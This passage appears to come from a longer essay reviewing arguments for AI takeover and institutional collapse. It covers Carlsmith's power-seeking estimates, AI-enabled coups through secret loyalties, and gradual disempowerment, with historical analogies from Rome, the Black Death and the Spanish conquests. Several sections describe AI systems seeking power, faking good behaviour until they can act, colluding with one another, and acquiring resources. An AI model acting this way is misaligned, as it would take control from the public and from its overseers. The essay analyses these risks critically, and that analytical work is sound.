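Carlsmith's version shows how much each step contributes. He estimated the probability that all six steps would hold by 2070, with each step's probability conditional on the steps above it. The last column gives the probabilities multiplied together, rounded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
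| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

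These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith calls them unstable. His lowest and highest plausible values gave results from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Multiplying many steps can mislead in either direction. The total tends to come out too low when people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to each step, and it can also be too low because a catastrophe could skip a step. The table is more useful for locating disagreements. On these figures, there is a 60 per cent chance that people would stop a trillion-dollar failure short of permanent disempowerment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance close to zero.

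The first five steps are empirical, although some are much easier to test than others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing systems. They can also measure how often a system seeks power in a test and how well training removes that behaviour, which bears on steps 3 and 4. Step 5 is harder to test, because a full test would be an actual takeover. Step 6 is largely a value judgement about a future run by machines.

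### Seizure by a small group

A takeover does not require an AI with goals of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could use obedient AI systems to seize a country. It counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies.

A small force can carry out a coup, provided the rest of the army stands aside. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. In an established democracy, soldiers mostly stay loyal to its institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a plotter can't count on enough of them to join in or stand aside. Civil servants provide a similar check. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather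 than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The check is imperfect, since a third official then carried out the order, but a ruler who has to rely on people must keep finding some who will agree.

If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a coup would not need those people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly insist that AI systems obey them personally. Somebody inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on to later systems they helped design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan better than everyone else. After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because the ruler would no longer depend on anyone's labour, including that of the original supporters.

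The first of these could happen without a plot. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. A government might deploy such robots in a war or emergency before anyone had resolved the question.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and the first two ways also assume that governments or armies adopt it widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Their remedies would restore the old check. Several independent groups would have access to the best systems, armies would buy from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough machines to stage a coup. AI systems would also refuse unlawful orders. The last remedy is awkward because a machine that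 can overrule its commander is close to the danger in the first route to takeover, and Davidson and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements.

### Intelligence, resources and time

Critics of the takeover argument often say that intelligence is not the same as power. Carlsmith himself warns that a system could outperform the best individual workers and still be no match for large human organisations equipped with good technology, including AI that works for them. Some versions of the argument build this step into a definition. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with several superpowers would win almost by definition, so the question is whether any system could acquire them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming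 To Kill You* similarly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the meaning of "intelligence".

The best reply is that AI could make up in numbers for what it lacks in intelligence. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI no cleverer than people could still defeat them if it came to rival humanity in population and resources. To gauge how large that population could be, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies.

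But the company would own those computers and could switch them off. The copies add to an AI's power only if it controls the machines they run on or can persuade people to leave them running. AI Frontiers reports an example from Yudkowsky and Soares of an AI acquiring resources. A language model with an account on the social network X asked for money to hire a server, and it now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. This is good evidence that people will give money to a machine, but much weaker evidence that a machine could keep it once its operators or a court objected. The company's ownership of the computers is less of an obstacle to a human plotter, because a chief executive or head of state may already have lawful command of them.

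Physical work also takes time. The need to run experiments and build chip factories, which may slow AI research, would slow a takeover too, and large construction projects are hard to hide. Kraus doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the story told by Yudkowsky and Soares. They answer that it would learn more than we do from existing data and simulations, build wide safety margins into its designs to cover what it didn't know, and use its first experiments to make later ones faster. These methods could greatly shorten the delay, but nobody knows by how much, and it probably varies by field.

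A slow takeover might still succeed. Carlsmith points out that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist, in which case an AI could take over factories instead of building them. A system with long-term goals could also behave well for years after its release and act only when people were less likely to correct it. The objection that a takeover would take time is therefore strongest against the claim that it would be quick. It weakens the claim that a takeover could happen at all only if people use the extra time to look for warning signs and can still act when they find them.

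### Rival systems

A would-be ruler, human or machine, would face opposition from other AI systems. Kraus suggests there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence appears, many of them working for people who don't want anyone to take over. Cheap AI monitors could read the messages and records of more powerful systems for signs of a plot. Bostrom's own conclusion applies only "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures arranged in advance, as quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on the chapter.

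The balance would fail if one project got far enough ahead. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be enormous. If research sped up less, or competitors could copy or steal the leader's work, several groups might remain close enough to restrain one another.

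Close competition among machines wouldn't necessarily protect people, though. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if nobody can reliably steer AI systems, the systems could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Carlsmith makes the same point using chimpanzees, which have no power over their future although no single human or institution rules the world. Rival systems help people only if enough of them are on people's side, and that is less likely if all the developers use similar training methods with the same flaw. Researchers can test whether AI systems would report one another or collude, at least in systems like today's.

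### If the goals are benign

Perhaps training will work. Carlsmith considers it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking "goes a long way", and he gave step 3 only a 40 per cent chance. Kraus adds that people could use AI to speed up research on alignment, the effort to make a system's goals match what people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second claim is sweeping. Researchers who can't verify a complete solution may still be able to check many useful parts of one, and a system with imperfect goals might still refuse to help in a takeover. Good behaviour in tests is encouraging but isn't conclusive, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well.

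Reliable obedience would remove the danger of an AI acting on its own goals, but it would make it easier for people to seize control using AI. Plotters need systems that do as they are told, so it matters a great deal whether developers align AI with the law and the public or with whoever gives the orders. The two dangers can also combine. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI only appeared obedient, it could later take power from the new ruler.

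## The argument that institutions would be outpaced or bypassed

Institutions could fail even if no one plotted against them and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Passing laws, deciding court cases and holding elections take months or years, which may be too slow for the changes AI brings. Private companies might do a government's work so well that few people still need the government. A government might also stop depending on its citizens.

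### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened within ten years. In this scenario, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a quite different and far riskier decision.

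If technology advanced ten times faster, institutions would have less time to respond to each change, because people would not think ten times faster and many institutions would keep to fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. To estimate the effect on any one institution, we can multiply its usual delay by the speed-up. At ten times the old pace, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of change, and a government elected for four years would have to deal with forty years' worth.

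They expect such a speed-up because research effort by AI could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that each year AI of a given ability needs about a tenth of the computing power it needed the year before, while the computing power available grows two and a half times, so the number of systems that could work at once grows about 25-fold. If this continues until machines contribute as much research as people do, they expect a hundred years of progress in less than ten. Diminishing returns could reduce the gain, and they accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

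Governments could use AI to keep up. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches people at all decision-making tasks, and suggests that it could adjust regulations in real time without constant human intervention. The rules would stay current, but fewer people would make or understand them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers could help a good deal, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of good decisions. They also argue that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them before the acceleration begins.

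### State failure before superintelligence

Samuel Hammond's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that states could collapse before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI would only have to match human experts for companies to copy it into billions of artificial workers. Hammond cites the Solow model, a basic model of economic growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. He imagines 5,000 years of economic history compressed into a couple of months. Superintelligence would arrive later, when the institutions meant to control it were already failing.

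A couple of months is hard to defend, because copying software can add workers but not factories. Hammond himself says capital will be the limit. In the usual textbook version of the model, if labour earns 60 per cent of income, ten times as much labour with the same buildings and machines produces only about four times the output. That would still be a huge upheaval, but further growth would have to wait for new buildings and machines.

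Hammond's longer account, the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), is slower and more plausible. It runs from 2024 to about 2045 and assumes that the US government hardly changes. In the early 2030s people use AI to file lawsuits faster than the courts can hear them, so commercial disputes move to private arbitration, where AI judges can rule in an afternoon. Income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants complicate their clients' tax affairs, so tax revenue falls. Inspectors can check only a small part of what they are supposed to regulate, and consumers come to trust private rating systems instead, while neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras.

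Each of these substitutions makes sense to the people who make it. But by the 2040s, many cities have become company towns with checkpoints, militias roam the countryside, and the United States would be a failed state without a few scattered self-governing enclaves. Engineers in one enclave prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and nobody has the authority to stop them.

Hammond cites ride-sharing as a small precedent. By his figures, taxis' share of New York's taxi and ride-sharing market fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and much of the control over quality and prices passed from a public commission to competing companies. This is good evidence that people will quickly abandon a public system when a private one serves them better. It is much weaker evidence for state collapse, since New York kept its police and courts, and the ride-sharing companies relied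 on both. A government that can still enforce the law and collect taxes can also take back functions it has lost.

The historical analogy in the series can also be used against the argument. The first part of *AI and Leviathan* links the English Civil War to the printing press, which was then about two centuries old. A delay that long is weak evidence of what happens when change is fast. Hammond also credits printing with helping to create the modern nation-state, so in his own example the old order broke down and a stronger one eventually replaced it.

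### States that are too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, describe two opposite ways AI could destroy a free society. They draw on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty requires a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a public strong enough to restrain it. A state that overpowers its public is a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, and one too weak to protect anybody is an "absent Leviathan".

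*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces countries through this scheme. It classes China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as despotic states and the Democratic Republic of Congo as an absent state, while the United Kingdom stays in the corridor. Its scores are best treated as illustrations, partly because its account of the Congo puts Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, although he took power in 1965.

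AI could strengthen a state because governments can regulate only what they can observe, and observation has always been expensive. If software monitors every camera, the police can punish every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers usually tolerate this, but the software made every instance visible to regulators, which led to a recall in 2022. Laws that are tolerable when officers use their judgement may become oppressive when machines enforce them perfectly.

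The same technology could weaken a state if private users adopt it faster. They could hide what they do behind complex financial structures and invented identities, while billions of AI agents produced more transactions than any regulator could follow. Civil liberties add to the imbalance by limiting how the state can use the technology. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines an almost perfect lie detector. An accused person could refuse to take the test in court, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of an employee's face. The existing ban on compulsory tests would be unenforceable.

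Hammond expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian controls as soon as they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, and he notes that China tightened its internet surveillance after watching the Arab Spring. A state could also be both repressive and weak, tracking protesters closely while failing to tax large companies.

AI could also help a country stay in the corridor. According to Bullock and colleagues, American tax officials audit many poor claimants of a tax credit partly because those returns are simple enough for the old rule-based software. More capable systems could examine the complicated returns of the rich, which would make the state both stronger and fairer.

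### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments treat citizens reasonably well partly because they depend on them.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
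2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work. Firms and governments that hold back lose ground to those that don't, so people are replaced even if nobody plans it.
3. As the need for people falls, so does the pressure to satisfy them.
4. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more.
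5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and they have no way to regain that power.

For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Businesses make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If wages dwindle, businesses will increasingly produce for whoever has the money, which could mean other businesses run by AI. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers lost ground as their communities failed. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even without human followers.

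States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a willing army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. They contrast these countries with rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

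AI could have the same effect as oil. Suppose, for example, that a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent, and that AI then triples national income but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
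| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government could now spend 21 to restore workers' lost take-home pay and still have 42 left, well above its old revenue of 26. But citizens have lost a means of putting pressure on it. Before, a general strike would have directly cut off more than two-thirds of the government's revenue and stopped much of the production that its capital taxes depended on. Now a strike would cost the government about a seventh of its revenue, and the machines would keep working. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such redistribution protects people's incomes by making people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

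The outcome changes if capital is hard to tax. If owners hide enough of their income to push the effective tax rate on capital below about 6.3 per cent, government revenue falls below its old level even though the economy has tripled, which results in Hammond's weak state. The same shift from wages to capital can therefore leave a government with so much revenue that it doesn't need its people, or with too little to serve them, depending on how well it collects tax.

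Neither result is automatic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet elected governments court them because they vote. The loss of tax revenue is therefore not enough to explain why voting would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians would also come to rely on AI to draft and even interpret laws, while citizens relied on it for news and advice. Elections would continue, but voters would find it harder to understand what the government was doing or to change it. Automated police could also prevent protests.

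*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that mass displacement of workers could bring unrest and undermine democratic institutions. This could happen long before people became powerless, when the police and army might still consist mainly of people, many with unemployed relatives. Unrest could damage civil order, but it could also force a government to change course while citizens still had some power over it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the destruction of democratic institutions by AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and also considers great abundance and freedom possible.

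One objection is that people with obedient and very capable AI could ask it how to stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough. A company's AI may help it beat its rivals even if every company would be better off with a common limit. Similarly, a country that took work back from its machines could fall behind the others. The claim that the loss would be permanent therefore assumes that competition stays intense and that agreements to limit it fail. People have made such agreements before, though seldom when the advantages of breaking them were so large.

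### Damage that builds up

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any breakdown, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow route that ends in collapse. The paper contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a sudden large event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. That event might be modest, because the earlier disruptions would have left the society less able to absorb it.

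Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use huge numbers of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and surveillance has become normal in democracies as well as dictatorships. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. A functioning government might be able to handle any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to manage. For example, people who no longer believe official information are harder to organise during a blackout.

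As a thought experiment, the scenario shows how the failures could connect, but not that they would outpace repairs. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, each disruption removes 10, and institutions restore 2 points a month. With six months between disruptions, the society recovers fully every time. With three months between them, it loses 4 points each time and is down to 40 in less than four years. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the outcome depends on whether disruptions arrive faster than institutions can repair the damage. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries, and she leaves the value of the critical threshold for others to work out.

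### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. According to Aalborg University's summary, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and consider existing institutions sufficient to keep people in control.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the development of products, their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on one. Early adopters use the editor to write simple apps, and much later people might come to expect software tailored to each of them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, this is because the later stages depend on slow, messy changes across society, which buying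 more chips cannot speed up. On this view, laws written now to prevent catastrophes from AGI would probably address the wrong problems.

As an example of this delay, Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used an AI model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms did not exist, but the tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the findings. They also report that the US government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, mostly for gathering and simplifying data and supporting decisions. It included no agents that carried out varied and complex tasks on their own.

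Slow adoption of AI is reassuring only if everyone adopts it slowly. A tax department that can't act on good information while the people it taxes are buying AI accountants fits Hammond's prediction. The delay is strong evidence against his claim about a couple of months, but much weaker evidence against his twenty-year account.

Slow adoption counts even less against gradual disempowerment, which could take fifty years. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electricity replaced muscle power and particular tasks, and people moved to other work. The dispute with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether there will be other work to move to once machines can do nearly all of it, and the speed of adoption does not settle that.

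Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, argue that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and that AI is another stage in it. This makes a complete break seem less likely, but industrialisation was itself rough. As Bullock and colleagues describe, free societies survived it by creating modern bureaucracies, social insurance and labour protections. Similar inventions may be enough if AI leaves a similar amount of time, but the precedent is much less reassuring if AI brings the same amount of change in ten years.

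In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the social effects of a technology are hard to predict from the technology itself. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. This is a good reason to distrust detailed timelines such as Hammond's. It also means that institutions will often prepare for the wrong problem, so how quickly they can correct themselves matters a great deal.

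Company surveys in 2026 show that use of AI is still rising, which both sides would expect. Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI don't distinguish drafting letters with a chatbot from letting software decide whom to hire. Hammond's account would gain support if the economy boomed while court backlogs grew, audits became rarer and tax revenue fell as a share of output. Narayanan and Kapoor's would gain support if public agencies adopted the same tools and the backlogs shrank. Testing Kasirzadeh's would require checking whether institutions recover from one disruption before the next arrives.

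Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A lasting fall in labour's share of output, far below its usual 60 per cent, would support their argument. Steady or rising wages would not refute it for some time, because in their simplified model wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. An earlier sign would come when a court or a minister overrules an automated system. People still have control if the organisation can carry out the order with its own staff and without intolerable losses, but they have already lost some of it if the organisation can't function without the system, even if wages are at a record high.

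## What past collapses and conquests show

History has no examples of superintelligence, but hundreds of states have ended. Some fell apart and some lost to invaders, while other states survived disasters that seem worse. Writers on AI draw many of their analogies from history, comparing a machine takeover to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, or a milder transformation to the Industrial Revolution.

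### The rising cost of complexity

*The Collapse of Complex Societies*, by the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988), defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The definition does not depend on how many people die. A complex society in this sense has specialised jobs, layers of officials and central control over a large territory. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "established" means the society had kept or built up its complexity for more than one or two generations.

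In Tainter's theory, societies add complexity to solve problems. If harvests fail, they dig canals and appoint officials to run them, and if enemies raid, they enlarge the army and raise taxes to feed it. They first try the solutions that need the fewest resources, so each later addition tends to need more and achieve less. In a hypothetical kingdom, every hundred officials consume 100 units of grain a year. The first hundred add 500 units to the harvest, the second hundred add 150 and the third hundred add only 60. The third hundred leave the kingdom poorer, but it can't easily dismiss them if the canals would close without them.

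A society in this position is vulnerable for two reasons. It has used up its reserves, so it must pay for its response to a drought or invasion out of current income. Its taxpayers also get less and less for their money, until provinces, landowners and peasants would do better on their own. The society then either breaks up or falls to an enemy that meets little resistance. Tainter therefore describes collapse as an economical choice for many of the people involved.

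He saw similar trends in modern societies. In 17 research laboratories in the 1950s, for example, spending had to grow by 450 per cent to double the amount of research. Better information technology lowers the cost of organisation, but he expected its returns to diminish too. AI would postpone the problem if it cut administrative costs faster than it created new things to administer. Hammond's courts, swamped by machine-written lawsuits, illustrate how AI could instead add work faster than it cut costs.

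Tainter's theory is difficult to test. Nobody has measured the total costs and benefits of a society's complexity, and Tainter calls his modern figures examples, not a rigorous examination of any economy. He also fits rival explanations into his own. If a drought seems to have destroyed a state, he answers that a healthy state would have coped with it. To refute him, we would need a way to identify unhealthy states before they collapsed.

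In *Theories and Models* (2023), Sabin Roman reviews competing explanations of societal collapse and finds that they share a weakness. Societies face shortages, invasions and class conflict throughout their existence, so blaming whichever came just before the end is cherry-picking. He prefers explanations in which several causes reinforce one another. His objection is weaker when the shock is of an entirely new kind, as smallpox was in the Americas and a superintelligence would be.

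A state can grow faster than its institutions. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes a state that formed in the tenth century amid very rapid economic, ecological and political change, then collapsed because its elite had failed to build the political, cultural and economic networks needed to stabilise it. This resembles the fear that AI will outpace government. Tainter might not count the Polish case as a collapse, however, since he excludes the Carolingian Empire as an unsuccessful attempt to build an empire.

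### Do states grow old?

If complexity gradually becomes a burden, old states should be more fragile than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) using survival analysis, which measures how the risk of death changes with age. They analysed 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University, and also used a second database, Seshat, with 291 political units.

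If the risk of ending is the same every year, the share of states that survive to age t is

e^(−λt)

where λ is the yearly risk. At 0.5 per cent a year, about 22 per cent of states would end within their first 50 years. Scheffer and colleagues found fewer early endings than a constant risk predicts. In their results, the risk rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. Human ageing is much harsher, since a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years.

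Early endings may seem rare only because many went unrecorded. A state that lasted fifteen years leaves few ruins, and historians may classify it as a rebellion. Suppose that 22 of every 100 states ended within 50 years, but records survive for only half of those 22. Historians would then see 11 early endings among 89 states, or 12 per cent, and would underestimate the risk to young states by almost half. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) combines a constant risk of ending with a chance of being recorded that increases with a state's age. This model fitted the main database about as well as the ageing model did, and Seshat slightly less well. Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing result, but the data cannot yet rule out his alternative.

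The end dates in the main database are also ambiguous. The historian of collapse Luke Kemp explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that they can mark the ruin of a whole society, a coup, or a change of dynasty. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending. The Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, two of the most famous collapses, are absent because experts disagree about their dates or about whether they were states. The two-century pattern therefore describes how long regimes last, not how often civilisations collapse.

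### Kemp on inequality and AI

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, argues that elites turn wealth into political power and use it to extract more wealth, which weakens the society until a crisis brings it down. The book covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025), an interview with Kemp. He adds that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse, because the state had been robbing them.

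He expects the next collapse to be worse, and lists AI and killer robots among the threats, along with nuclear weapons and the climate crisis. At a talk in April 2026, described in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026), he said that without stronger checks AI was more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He suggested that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions that private companies now make about dangerous technology. He worries mainly about the people who control AI, so his concern is closest to the fear of an AI-enabled coup.

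Most premodern states were very unequal, including the ones that lasted for centuries. To show that inequality shortens a state's life, Kemp needs to compare more and less equal states that faced similar dangers. He points to ancient Athens, which filled public offices by lottery to stop elites from accumulating power. But Athenian democracy lasted slightly less than two centuries, with interruptions, from 508 BCE until a foreign power ended it in 322 BCE.

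### The end of the Western Roman state

In the third century the Roman Empire faced invasions on several frontiers and repeated civil wars. In the interview *Fragile, impermanent things*, Tainter describes how the government and army grew in response, and how peasants had to pay for both from their harvests. The state also debased its money, and by about 270 its main silver coin contained less than 5 per cent silver. These measures worked for a time, and the western half of the empire survived for another two centuries, but holding roughly the same territory cost more.

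In the fifth century, each province Rome lost to invaders reduced the tax revenue that paid for soldiers to defend the rest, which made further losses more likely. The Vandals' capture of Carthage in 439 was especially damaging because North Africa supplied Italy with both grain and revenue. Overtaxed peasants did little to resist the invaders. The rich had more to defend, but they were few. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), one calculation puts late Roman inequality at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. In 476 the army commander Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy and did not appoint another.

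Historians who stress continuity point out that Odoacer and his successors kept Roman law and Roman officials, the Senate still met, and bishops went on running their cities. Archaeologists find a much sharper break. In Britain, towns and the use of coins almost disappeared within a few decades. The city of Rome, which once had about a million inhabitants, had well under 100,000 by the late sixth century. The two accounts are compatible, because law and religion survived in many places where long-distance trade and mass production did not.

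Complexity alone cannot easily explain the fall of the western Roman Empire, because the eastern half had much the same laws, army and bureaucracy and lasted until 1453. According to the encyclopaedia article *Joseph Tainter*, the east could not break up into simpler units because it bordered a powerful Persian empire. Competition with a strong neighbour can thus force a state to stay complex despite the burden. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar trap for countries that automate.

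### The Black Death

By most estimates, the plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between 30 and 60 per cent of the population in about five years. This is at least double the share of deaths in Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation, though only on one continent. Europe's states did not fall, which suggests that loss of life alone is not enough to destroy civil order.

Institutions came under great strain during the Black Death. In England, the king postponed Parliament in 1349 and the royal courts temporarily stopped sitting. So many priests died that the Bishop of Bath and Wells allowed the dying to confess to a lay person, even a woman. In Strasbourg and many other towns, mobs and councils blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. But by June 1349 the English government had issued an ordinance to hold wages at their old level, and its officials were soon fining people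 who broke it. Manor courts recorded the deaths of tenants and the names of their heirs, and before long England and France were at war again.

One reason is that the plague killed people but left fields, mills, tools and written records intact. Most official posts needed skills that many survivors had, and most families lived close to their food. In the Solow model, with labour's share of income again at 60 per cent, losing 40 per cent of the workers and none of the land or tools cuts total output by about 26 per cent but raises output per survivor by about 23 per cent. The real economy was far more disorderly than the model, but survivors eventually earned higher wages.

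The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but the resulting shortage of workers gave many survivors more power. Landlords competed for tenants, laws capping wages failed in the long run, and serfdom faded in England over the next century or so, even though the government crushed a large peasant rising in 1381. Widespread automation would have the opposite effect if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, it made rulers less dependent on workers. Ordinary people could therefore lose power even if AI killed nobody.

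A modern country that lost the same share of its people might fare worse. It would need enough engineers, drivers and technicians still at work to supply electricity and food, and few city dwellers could feed themselves if deliveries stopped.

### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec Empire in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The empire had millions of subjects, but many resented paying tribute to its capital, Tenochtitlan. The independent state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Cortés entered the capital as a guest, took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage, and ruled through him for some months. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma died, and Cortés escaped with heavy losses.

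Smallpox then reached Tenochtitlan and killed thousands, including Moctezuma's successor. In 1521 Cortés returned with tens of thousands of native soldiers, and the city fell after a siege of nearly three months. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the victory as much to disease as to Spanish arms and strategy.

In Peru, disease seems to have arrived before the invaders. An epidemic, probably smallpox, is thought to have killed the Inca emperor in the 1520s, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. Francisco Pizarro met the winner, Atahualpa, in the town of Cajamarca in November 1532. With 168 men, he seized Atahualpa in a surprise attack and killed thousands of his followers in an afternoon. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his armies held back while his subjects delivered a ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro executed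 him the following July and occupied the Inca capital, Cuzco, in November with help from Atahualpa's native enemies.

The centralisation that had made the Inca state strong also made it easier to capture, because officials across the Andes were used to obeying one man. In Mexico, by contrast, the Aztec nobles chose a new ruler and drove the Spaniards out. The conquerors in both countries kept many local lords in place to collect tribute and supply workers, so daily order in a village could survive the loss of the empire. Resistance also continued long after the famous dates of the conquests, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

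### Conquest as an analogy for superintelligence

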